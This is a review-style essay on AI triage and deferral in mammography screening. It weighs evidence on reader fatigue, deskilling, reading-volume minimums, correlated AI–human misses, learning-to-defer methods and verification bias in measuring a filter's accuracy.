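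*Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports a similar problem with a shortened type of breast MRI. As batches of scans from an enriched set got longer, readers tended to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50. The researchers suggest that MRI tires readers sooner than mammography because each scan contains more images. If so, how long people can read accurately depends on the effort each case requires as well as the number of cases. Readers could then reach their limit sooner with a filtered mammography queue than with an unfiltered one.

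Studies of general hospital radiology also suggest that heavy work leads to errors. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes ten trainees who worked shifts of more than ten hours. Their preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In another study, of 2.9 million exams, major discrepancies were more common with longer shifts and higher volumes. The cases in these studies are more varied than screening exams, and the shifts were much longer than a reading session, so lack of sleep may explain part of the effect.

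The pace of work also matters. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, the performance of 22 baggage screeners declined little when images came at a low or medium rate, but fell at a high rate. A hospital could cause the same decline by expecting radiologists to read a filtered list at their old average pace. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 50 seconds per exam overall, but 67 seconds on exams not tagged normal.

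None of these studies measured fatigue in a triaged queue over months. PRAIM ran for almost 20 months and recorded reading times, but it didn't measure fatigue, and its radiologists still read the easy exams. The Córdoba researchers acknowledged that their simulation couldn't show how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30% of exams.

### A deferral system that allows for tiredness

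An AI system that defers cases could take the reviewer's fatigue into account when it decides which ones to send. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed a method of this kind called FALCON. It represents a reviewer whose accuracy first rises, as she warms up, and then falls. If n is the number of cases she has judged in the session, her accuracy up to the peak is

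start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²

and after the peak it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid)))

n_peak is the number of cases at which she performs best, n_mid is the middle of the decline, and k sets the steepness of the decline. In a session of 100 cases, one example curve starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after 5 cases, falls to 85% by about the 38th and reaches 73% by the 60th. Only cases she judges herself count towards n, and she doesn't recover until the next session.

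The system learns by trial and error which cases to send to a human reviewer. It receives a reward for each correct final answer, whether hers or the AI's, and a penalty if her share of the cases falls outside a set range. Each case she reviews makes her less accurate on later ones, so the system learns to send her the cases where her review helps most. Whether she sees a borderline case can therefore depend on how many cases she has already judged that day.

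Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, photographs labelled by emotion, microscope images of mouse bone, and slides of colon tissue. They compared methods by accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between AI and human. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, with 84.1% on the colon slides against 83.2% for the next best method. On the everyday objects, its lead was 0.8 percentage points when reviewers hardly tired and 5 points when they tired quickly (with each method trained on that pattern of fatigue), so the method's value depends heavily on how much real reviewers tire.

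The reviewers in these tests were simulated. Zhang and colleagues based the shape of the curves on psychological research and drew the numbers at random from ranges they chose. Their one comparison with real people used a 1997 study of mammography film reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. FALCON again did best with this curve, but the researchers applied it to simulated reviewers of colon slides. The English data, from far more readers in routine practice, show no comparable fall in sensitivity over 200 exams.

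The simulation also leaves out the main way triage could tire people, because every case adds the same amount of fatigue, however hard it is. A reviewer at a given point in the session is also as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as about an ambiguous one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the first limit and plan to let fatigue vary with the difficulty of the case.

Measuring a real reviewer's curve would be hard in screening. The median reader in the English trial examined 5,640 women in a year, of whom about 50 had a cancer that screening detected. That is too few cancers, spread over every position in a session, to show when the reader's sensitivity begins to fall. FALCON avoids measuring individual reviewers by training on a wide range of curves, but this helps only if those curves roughly match how real reviewers tire.

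## Do reviewers lose skill when they stop seeing routine cases?

The trials of AI triage in mammography didn't test whether radiologists lose skill, and the closest evidence, from colonoscopy, is mixed. After doctors in Poland began using AI for some colonoscopies, they found fewer precancerous growths in those they did without it, but a later Norwegian study found no lasting decline. In both studies, the AI assisted with cases and didn't remove any. The effect on reading volume is easier to predict. If a filter removed 60% of readings in England, at most half of the current readers could still read the minimum number of exams the screening programme requires.

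### What a reader could lose

"Deskilling" can mean that radiologists forget what ordinary healthy breasts look like or that they get too little practice. It can also mean that those who train on filtered lists never acquire skills their older colleagues have.

Each of these possibilities would need different evidence. A radiologist who has lost her sense of what a normal scan looks like should raise more false alarms when she returns to an unfiltered list. If skill depends on volume, readers who take on more filtered lists to keep up their case numbers should stay as good as before. To find out whether training suffers, researchers would have to compare radiologists who trained on filtered lists with those who trained on full ones, testing both groups without AI.

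Going by PRAIM's counts, a radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year sees about 31 detectable cancers. If the AI closed the exams it tagged as normal, she would read about 2,160 and still see about 31 cancers. She would lose almost no practice with cancers, but would see about 2,800 fewer healthy women. Because the filter leaves her the more worrying images, she might get used to odd-looking tissue and recall fewer women, or forget how ordinary most breasts look and recall more.

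### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of exams in which the endoscopist finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected polyps on the screen, and the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared exams from the three months before the AI was introduced with exams from the three months after on days when it was off, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

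The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI's prompts and were less focused without them.

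A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. But they may not have been much busier overall, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the study counted only diagnostic exams. The suspension may have changed the mix of patients more than the total number.

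Detection was also surprisingly low with the AI on, at 25.3%. In a randomised trial, the same system had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so with the same doctors and similar patients the rate should have been about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. Patients or schedules may have changed, or the endoscopists may have begun to inspect the bowel less carefully whether or not they were using AI.

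The fall was also very uneven. The five women among the endoscopists account for about two-thirds of it (calculated from the reported counts). Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to fall back by chance. They call their work "hypothesis-generating" in their published reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

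Even if the AI caused the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The study's counts support his view, since 47% of the exams in the later period were done without AI.

The study provides little evidence about filtering, because the endoscopists still examined every patient and saw plenty of healthy bowel. The result is more relevant to the AI marks that radiologists see in many triage systems. A radiologist who has come to depend on these marks might read scans less accurately when the software fails.

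### Later studies of the same question

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the exams in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

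| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall of more than about five percentage points, a limit slightly smaller than the Polish drop. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using it altogether.

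The experienced Norwegian endoscopists had less reason to become dependent on the AI, because it didn't help them find more polyps. The 5 mm limit could also hide a decline in finding smaller polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per exam didn't change, so the endoscopists there may have missed mainly small adenomas. Among the inexperienced Norwegians, ordinary learning could have masked a loss of skill, since their last phase came about 17 months after their first. Three of them also did 25 or fewer exams in that last phase.

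A Japanese study with three years of follow-up also found no decline in exams without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. But the study took place at a single centre, some of its team had developed the AI, and the experience doctors gained over three years could again have hidden a loss of skill. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) disputes the reassuring interpretation, because doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in exams without AI as in exams with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but that would be a problem with using the AI rather than evidence that doctors had lost skill. The study also matched patients instead of randomising them, so the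 two groups may have differed in ways the matching did not account for.

Evidence on trainees is even thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares the later work of endoscopists who trained with AI and those who trained without it, and reports better quality measures for those who trained with it. The study had only six endoscopists, and the AI flagged possible findings without hiding any cases.

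A trainee radiologist might learn about cancer faster from a filtered list. At PRAIM's rates, 5,000 exams left after filtering would contain about 71 detectable cancers, compared with 31 in 5,000 ordinary exams. But she would have less chance to learn how much unremarkable breasts vary, which she would need to know if she ever had to read without the filter.

### Reading volume and accuracy

Mammography readers who read more exams raise fewer false alarms but don't clearly find more cancers. The largest analysis, *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), covers 759 English readers and 6.1 million women. Readers with 2,000 exams a year recalled 5.8% of women, compared with 5.3% for those with 5,000 and 4.5% for those with 10,000. The cancer detection rate hardly differed, at 7.6 or 7.7 per 1,000.

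Studies in Norway and Quebec, which the English analysis summarises, also linked higher volume mainly to fewer false positives, although a Scottish study of 37 readers found no differences by volume. In Norway, cancer detection held steady up to 10,000 readings a year and then tended to fall. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* also found a difference mainly in false positives when 28 radiologists read the same 200 exams. Those who didn't routinely read mammograms had about the same sensitivity as those who did (84% and 85%) but lower specificity (56% and 66%).

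If volume causes the difference, a reader who went from 10,000 to 4,000 exams a year would recall about 5.4% of women instead of 4.5%. But programmes may instead give more work to readers who are already good. The English analysis also couldn't adjust for years of experience, and it couldn't count interval cancers, so it could have missed a difference in sensitivity.

The pattern fits the idea that readers learn to dismiss harmless findings by seeing many exams of healthy women, but it doesn't show which of those exams they learn from. These readers worked through ordinary lists, so those who read more exams saw more of both the plain and the puzzling ones. If readers learn mostly from the puzzling exams, a filter that removes the plain ones would do little damage to their skill.

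### How many readers could still meet the minimum

Screening programmes disagree widely about how many readings are enough. The United States requires 960 every two years and Australia 2,000 a year, according to *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* recommends a target of 2,000 and notes that rural radiologists struggle to reach it. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* reports that a European guideline group suggests 3,500 to 11,000.

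England's guidance for readers, *Breast screening*, sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year. At least 4,000 must be screening exams, and the rest can come from women with symptoms. The 5,000 minimum originally came from expert opinion. In the English analysis, 42% of readers read fewer than 5,000 screening exams a year.

If a programme has V readings a year, a filter removes a fraction f of them, and each reader needs at least m, the largest number of readers who can meet the minimum is

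V × (1 − f) / m

Over three years between 2014 and 2017, 863 English readers examined about 6.47 million women. With two readings per woman, that is about 4.31 million readings a year, or 5,000 per reader. The table shows how many readers could meet various minimum workloads if the programme shared out the work as efficiently as possible.

| Minimum screening exams per reader | Readers without a filter | Readers if a filter removes 60% |
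|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 862 | 345 |
| 4,000 (England's current screening minimum) | 1,078 | 431 |
| 2,000 (Australia's minimum) | 2,156 | 862 |

If all 863 readers stayed and shared the remaining work equally, each would read only about 2,000 exams a year, below the English minimum of 4,000. If everyone's list shrank by 60% instead, only readers who now have at least 10,000 exams a year would still meet the minimum, and three-quarters of the English radiologists had no more than about 7,000. Norway's 95 breast radiologists double-read about 247,000 exams a year. After a 60% cut, only about 49 of them could still read 4,000 each.

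A programme could let half its readers stop screening and give their work to the rest, but it would then have little cover if the AI failed, because the 431 remaining English readers would each have to read at a rate of 10,000 exams a year. That is the top of the range that the Norwegian researchers considered optimal. Sharing lists between hospitals would help smaller centres but wouldn't increase the total number of exams. England's *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* lets a service help another only if its own readers still reach the minimum.

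Lowering the minimum would be simpler, and may be reasonable if each filtered exam provides more practice than an ordinary one. But minimums also make it possible to check how well people read. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist must read about 2,770 screening exams a year to show with 95% confidence that her performance is adequate. She might need fewer exams from a filtered list, since it contains nearly as many cancers as the full list.

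### Ways to keep skills up

The most direct remedy is to put some of the filtered-out cases back into the queue without marking them. This would restore both volume and experience of plain, healthy breasts, but it would undo much of the reduction in readings. To give all 863 English readers 4,000 exams each, the programme would have to restore two-thirds of the readings it had saved, cutting the reduction from 60% to 20%. The saving in hours would shrink less, because these exams are quick to read. The volume studies didn't test this remedy, so the case for it rests on reasoning about what readers need.

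Planting known cancers addresses a different problem, which is that people tend to miss rare things. Airports do something similar with threat image projection. The software adds an artificial weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats much more often than real ones occur, and get immediate feedback. Their hit rate on artificial threats doesn't by itself prove that they catch more real ones, because they may learn to recognise the artificial images.

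In mammography, Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant exams with known cancers in its ordinary workflow, but they did it to measure misses and didn't test whether it improved anyone's reading. A filtered queue already has more cancers than an ordinary list, so planting would make more sense in a low-risk pile that one person still reads, as in MASAI. At the rate found in PRAIM's normal-tagged exams, a reader would see fewer than one detectable cancer in 4,000 exams. Bringing those 4,000 exams up to the ordinary rate would take about 24 planted cancers. If the planted cancers made her more willing to flag exams, as the experiments on prevalence suggest, she would also recall more healthy women.

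Test sets with feedback are easier to organise, and England already requires its readers to take part in a scheme such as PERFORMS. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* cites American and Australian studies that link regular feedback to better specificity, but those studies measured performance on test sets, not in routine screening. Most test sets also contain far more cancers than a screening list, so they are a poor reminder of what an ordinary day's exams look like.

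Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The decline in Poland appeared at centres that already alternated between AI and unaided work, so if AI caused it, rotation alone didn't prevent it. Rotation might still protect the skills of reviewers who stop seeing routine cases, which didn't happen to the Polish endoscopists.

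MASAI also had a form of rotation, because the same radiologists read exams from both groups and so kept practising ordinary double reading throughout the trial. Readers in a programme that used triage for every exam would get no such practice, and we can't tell from MASAI's results how well they would read after several years.

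## Do AI and human reviewers miss the same cases?

AI systems and radiologists miss the same cancers more often than they would if their errors were unrelated, but each also catches cancers that the other misses. Shared misses limit what an AI can add as an extra reader. They also make an AI filter safer, because closing an exam that radiologists would have cleared anyway doesn't cause an additional missed cancer.

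### Misses that add and misses that multiply

When an AI closes low-risk exams, screening finds a cancer only if the AI leaves the exam in the queue and the reader then flags it. When the AI acts as an extra reader, screening misses a cancer only if both the AI and the human reader miss it.

Let a be the share of cancers the AI misses, h the share the reader misses, and b the share both miss. The total share missed is then

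with the AI as a filter: a + h − b

with the AI as an extra reader: b

If the AI and the reader make errors independently, the share of cancers both miss is the product of their miss rates. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers and the reader misses 20%. Out of 1,000 cancers, the reader alone would miss 200. Using the AI as a filter, so that the reader sees only the cases it flags, raises the total to 280. Using it as an extra reader, so that a cancer is missed only if both miss it, cuts the total to 20.

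Independence is unlikely, because both judge the same image and a faint tumour is hard for either to see. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

b = ah + ρ√(a(1 − a)h(1 − h))

The table keeps the same error rates and changes only the overlap.

| Errors | Missed by both | Missed with a filter | Missed with an extra reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 20 | 280 | 20 |
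| Correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 56 | 244 | 56 |
| Every AI miss is also a human miss (ρ = 0.67) | 100 | 200 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the AI misses 100 cancers, but using it as a filter adds no missed cancers because the human readers would have missed the same ones. In general, a filter adds a − b missed cancers, the ones it closes that a person would have caught. An AI used as an extra reader catches h − b cancers that the human readers miss. Other things being equal, a programme should therefore prefer an AI that misses the same cancers as its readers if it wants a filter, or different ones if it wants an extra reader.

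False alarms follow the opposite pattern. When the AI acts as a filter, a healthy woman is recalled only if both the AI and the reader are wrong about her, but when it acts as an extra reader, one mistake is enough. Sossavi and colleagues include a simulation in which a flag from either the AI or a single radiologist led to a recall. It found as many cancers as double reading, but recalled up to 25.5% of women instead of 13.4%. A consensus conference can dismiss many such false alarms. But the radiologists must then also agree to recall a woman whose cancer only the AI has flagged, so the workflow combines both arrangements.

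### How much the errors overlap

Measuring the overlap requires finding cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* used a national cancer registry, which listed 143 cancers within 12 months of screening. Radiologists had found 100 of them and the AI had found 96. Both missed 26, compared with the roughly 14 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was about 0.39.

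If the AI had been used as a filter at that threshold, it would have screened out 21 of the 100 cancers the radiologists found. As an extra reader, it would have found 17 that they missed. If the AI's errors had been independent of the radiologists', the loss would have been about 33 and the gain about 29. Both figures were lower because the AI and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers.

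Two other studies counted only cancers that the AI or the human readers had found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* compared an AI with double reading in 15,356 women. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covered women who had already had cancer in the other breast.

| Study | Found by both | Found only by radiologists | Found only by the AI | Missed by both |
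|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry study | 79 | 21 | 17 | 26 |
| Third-reader study | 92 | 13 | 10 | Not counted |
| Survivors | 205 | 38 | 66 | Not counted |

In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the tenth of exams with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 38% of interval cancers. The AI was therefore much less likely to flag a cancer that the radiologists had not found.

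Some of these shared misses aren't really errors, because the cancer was invisible or had not yet formed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening exams of 46 interval cancers, knowing that cancer had followed. The AI had given 19 of the exams a low score of 1 to 7, and the radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 12 of those. The AI had given another 17 the top score of 10, so it might have prompted a second look at some of the cancers that screening missed.

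### What a filter costs at a low threshold

The losses in the table above are much larger than a well-designed filter should cause, because they were calculated at the threshold where the AI would flag an exam as suspicious. A filter closes only exams that score far below that threshold.

PRAIM's tagged exams suggest that filtering out the exams the AI tagged normal would have lost 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers, or 1.6%. This estimate excludes cancers that the AI tagged normal and the radiologists also missed, because a filter would not have changed the outcome for those women. If the tag itself made radiologists miss about 16 more cancers, enough to explain the whole gap between PRAIM's two groups, the estimated loss would be about 2.1%.

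In the Norwegian study, a larger filter that closed the 70% of exams with the lowest scores would have missed a similar share, 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. The share was higher in AITIC, at 11 of 198 cancers (5.6%).

The number of cancer detections lost to the filter also depends on how many people would otherwise have read the exam. By the manufacturer's account, only one of AITIC's two standard readers had detected the cancer in 10 of those 11 cases. A single reader would therefore have found about 6 of the 11 on average, so the same filter would have lost about half as many detections in a single-reading programme.

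*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes an older study with a worse result. In that 2021 analysis of 9,581 exams, the AI scored 7 of 68 cancers low enough for a filter to close the exams. Six of the seven were spiculated masses, whose radiating lines are a classic sign of cancer. Seven cancers are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a cancer with a low AI score wouldn't always be hard for a person to see.

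### Which cancers each side misses

The most consistent difference is in lobular cancer, which begins in the milk-producing glands and often spreads in thin strands without forming a clear lump. In the third-reader study, the AI found 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found 7. Among the survivors, the AI found 16 of 17 and radiologists found 9. Lobular cancers were also overrepresented among the cancers human readers missed in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They made up 15 of the 95 cancers in the study, but 6 of the 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed.

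The AI's misses in the third-reader study are more worrying if the AI is used as a filter. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, a type that tends to grow quickly and doesn't respond to hormone treatment. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type. The average radiologist found 10 of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the AI found 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

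Most of the cancers the AI missed scored 9, just below the threshold for a consensus discussion, so a filter would have left them for the readers. Only four, or 3.8% of the 105 cancers found by double reading, scored 7 or less, the range that AITIC closed. But three of those four were triple-negative, a more dangerous type. If filters tend to miss the more dangerous cancers, counting missed cancers would understate the harm, though three cases are too few to establish that.

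Studies conflict on whether AI is more likely than human readers to miss small cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that readers missed. In the third-reader study, however, the AI found 36 of 39 invasive cancers of up to 10 mm, while the average radiologist found 28. The two studies used different software. Van Winkel and colleagues also counted a cancer as missed by humans if even one of several readers missed it, so their human misses include cancers that most readers found.

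The AI can also miss a cancer in an exam it scores highly. For one woman in the third-reader study, the AI gave the exam its top score because of a finding in the right breast, but her cancer was in the left. The researchers counted this as a miss, but it would have counted as a success if they had compared only exam scores with diagnoses.

### Using the AI only where it is confident

An AI can be less accurate than radiologists overall and still improve their results if its errors are concentrated in the cases it passes on to them. Leibig and colleagues showed this in a 2022 simulation. On exams from two screening sites that had not supplied training data, the AI alone did worse than the average radiologist, but the combination did better than either.

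| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The combination uses both arrangements. Below the lower threshold, the AI works as a filter, so its misses add to the radiologist's. Above the upper threshold, it flags exams and can catch cancers the radiologist would have missed. Leibig and colleagues set the lower threshold to keep about 97% of cancers, so the filter could lower sensitivity by at most about 3 percentage points. Since sensitivity rose by 2.6 points overall, the AI's flags must have added roughly 3 to 6 points.

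These results can't show whether the AI misses the same cancers that both radiologists miss, because the data included only cancers that double reading had found. If both readers had overlooked a cancer, neither catching nor missing it would have changed the AI's measured accuracy. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study and employed several of its researchers.

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists in her team's Dutch deferral study also made more mistakes on exams the AI was uncertain about. She was surprised that the types of cancer did not differ between the certain and uncertain exams.

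Radiologists did worse on the deferred exams than on the others, but they still did better than the AI, so their mistakes don't mean that deferral was wrong. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that on the deferred exams, where the AI was uncertain, its sensitivity was lower than the radiologists' at the same specificity. On the exams where the AI was certain, their sensitivity was comparable.

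Only one cancer that radiologists had detected would have been missed because the AI was confidently wrong. It was an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and according to RSNA, the first radiologist had also cleared the exam. The second had flagged it, and arbitration led to her recall. To match double reading, the AI had to send radiologists 91.1% of exams when it used only the malignancy score, but 61.9% when it also used uncertainty.

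### How a system learns which cases to defer

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem "learning to defer". In the simplest method, the AI calculates a probability for each possible answer and defers the case to a human if the highest probability falls below a threshold. The Dutch system works similarly but uses entropy to measure confidence.

The AI's confidence alone doesn't show whether a reviewer would do better. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two cases. On a blurred image, the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 35%. On a clear but unusual image, the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer 2%. A system that uses only confidence sends the reviewer the blurred image, which raises the chance of error on that image by 5 percentage points. Sending the unusual image instead would lower the chance of error on that image by 8 points.

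A better method therefore predicts both the AI's errors and the human reviewer's. Pesenti and colleagues describe a version called Compare Confidence, which trains a second model on past human decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be wrong. It then sends human reviewers the cases where they have the greatest advantage over the AI.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that a rule of this form is the best possible for any given AI. If people can review only a limited share of cases, the system should defer a case when

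expected AI error − expected human error > t

The threshold t is zero if people have time to review every case on which they would do better than the AI, and it rises as they have less time. An estimate of expected human error has to account for disagreement among experts. If half of all experts would flag an exam, half are wrong whichever answer is true, so a method that replaces them with one average opinion will misjudge how often a person errs.

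In the remaining method, the system learns the AI's predictions and the deferral rule together. An AI trained to decide every case spends effort on cases that people will end up deciding, and Okati and colleagues show that it is then usually not the best AI for a shared workload. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the AI on all the cases.
2. Compare its error on each case with that of the recorded human decision.
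3. Assign the cases with the largest human advantage to people, up to the limit on their time.
4. Retrain the AI only on the cases it keeps, then repeat from step 2.
5. Train a separate model to recognise which new cases to defer, since nobody knows the true answer or the person's decision in advance.

Training an AI this way does little to make it accurate on the cases it defers. Showing reviewers its predictions on those cases could therefore do more harm than showing them predictions from an AI trained on all cases.

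### If people change with the queue

These methods usually assume that human accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. In Okati's model, the person's answer comes from a probability distribution that depends only on the case. Under this assumption, a radiologist is as likely to miss a particular tumour on an ordinary list as on one from which the AI has removed every easy exam. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues is evidence against this, since volunteers' accuracy on each class changed with the mix of images.

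If the assumption is wrong, a system can defer cases that it should have kept. Suppose it defers 400 cases on which the AI would make 56 errors (14%), because past records suggest that people would make only 40 (10%). Deferral appears to avoid 16 errors, but that advantage disappears if the human error rate on the new queue rises by 4 percentage points. At a 15% error rate, people would make 60 errors, four more than the AI would have made alone.

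The proof that the rule is best also fails if deferring one more case changes how people judge the others, because it relies on comparing AI and human error on each case separately. The system would then have to evaluate whole queues, since a case worth deferring in one queue may not be worth deferring in another. Retraining on people's new decisions may not fix this, because a new rule produces a new queue, which could change their accuracy again.

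Reviewers could also become more accurate. If a richer queue holds their attention, a system trained on their old records will underestimate their accuracy and defer too few cases to them.

Leibig's and Verboom's studies both used decisions that radiologists had made on ordinary lists, so they also assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions on a filtered list. The share of cancers in the queue barely changed in either study, so a shift in how readily radiologists call an exam suspicious is a smaller concern than it would be with a filter that removes only low-risk exams. But the deferred Dutch exams were harder for people as well as for the AI, and neither study could test how accurately radiologists would read such exams for hours at a time.

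## How can accuracy be measured when nobody checks the filtered-out cases?

Accuracy can be measured only if someone examines a sample of the filtered-out cases or waits to see which ones later prove positive. If a programme does neither, the usual calculation gives the filter a sensitivity of 100%, however many positives it filtered out. In breast screening, a useful audit takes thousands of exams. Waiting takes two years or more and also counts cancers that nobody could have seen on the images. Many published estimates avoid both methods by reusing old human decisions, which creates other problems.

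### How missed positives drop out of the count

Hospitals mostly biopsy people whose test looked abnormal, so they learn much less about people whose test looked normal. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an imaginary programme that screens 500 patients.

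| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, imaging detected 50 of the 55 who were ill, a sensitivity of 91%. But the programme biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal images and only a tenth of the others, so most of the cases that imaging missed were not counted. If everyone had had a biopsy, the sensitivity would have been about 67 of 117, or 57%. Counting only biopsied patients also understates specificity, which was 58% in that group and 91% overall.

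When an AI filter closes cases, nobody in the second row is biopsied. The only ill patients counted are then the 50 who were flagged, so the filter gets a perfect score, as would one that closed cases at random.

Researchers often overlook the problem of unchecked cases. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review of 112 studies of medical tests in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them.

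### The standard correction

The last column of the table uses a method that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed. It takes the rate of disease among the people who were checked and applies it to the unchecked people with the same test result. The corrected sensitivity is

n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people the test flagged and cleared, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of checked people in each group who had the disease. If several tests influenced who was checked, researchers can extend the method to cover them, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests.

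The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was checked. Doctors break this assumption when they biopsy a woman with a normal mammogram because she has found a lump. She is more likely to have cancer than other women with normal mammograms, so p₂ comes out too high and the corrected sensitivity too low.

A good filter causes a different problem because it leaves very few misses to count. In the example, each biopsied patient with a normal image represents ten patients. If the biopsies had found two ill patients in that group instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one and 100% with none. If nobody in the group has a biopsy, p₂ is zero divided by zero, so the correction can't be calculated.

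Estimates corrected for unchecked cases can be imprecise even in large studies. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom were checked, for a test with a true AUC of 0.75. The corrected AUC was between 0.58 and 0.86 in 95% of the runs, which is about as imprecise as an estimate from a study of 100 people who were all checked.

### Waiting for the missed cancers to appear

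Cancer registries can supply some of the missing outcomes. A programme can match its screening records against the registry and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, without calling any woman back. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reports that most programmes that screen every two years have between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens.

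Most interval cancers appear in the second year after screening. The Irish programme recorded 5.8 per 10,000 screens in the first year and 13.4 in the second, so a count after one year would have included fewer than a third of the two-year total.

Most interval cancers aren't reading errors. When radiologists re-examine the earlier screening images, they classify only about 20–25% of these cancers as missed, and the majority were not visible. In one Dutch region, 31% of first-year interval cancers had been missed, compared with 19% of those from the second year, so counting only first-year cancers gives a smaller number that reflects reading quality better.

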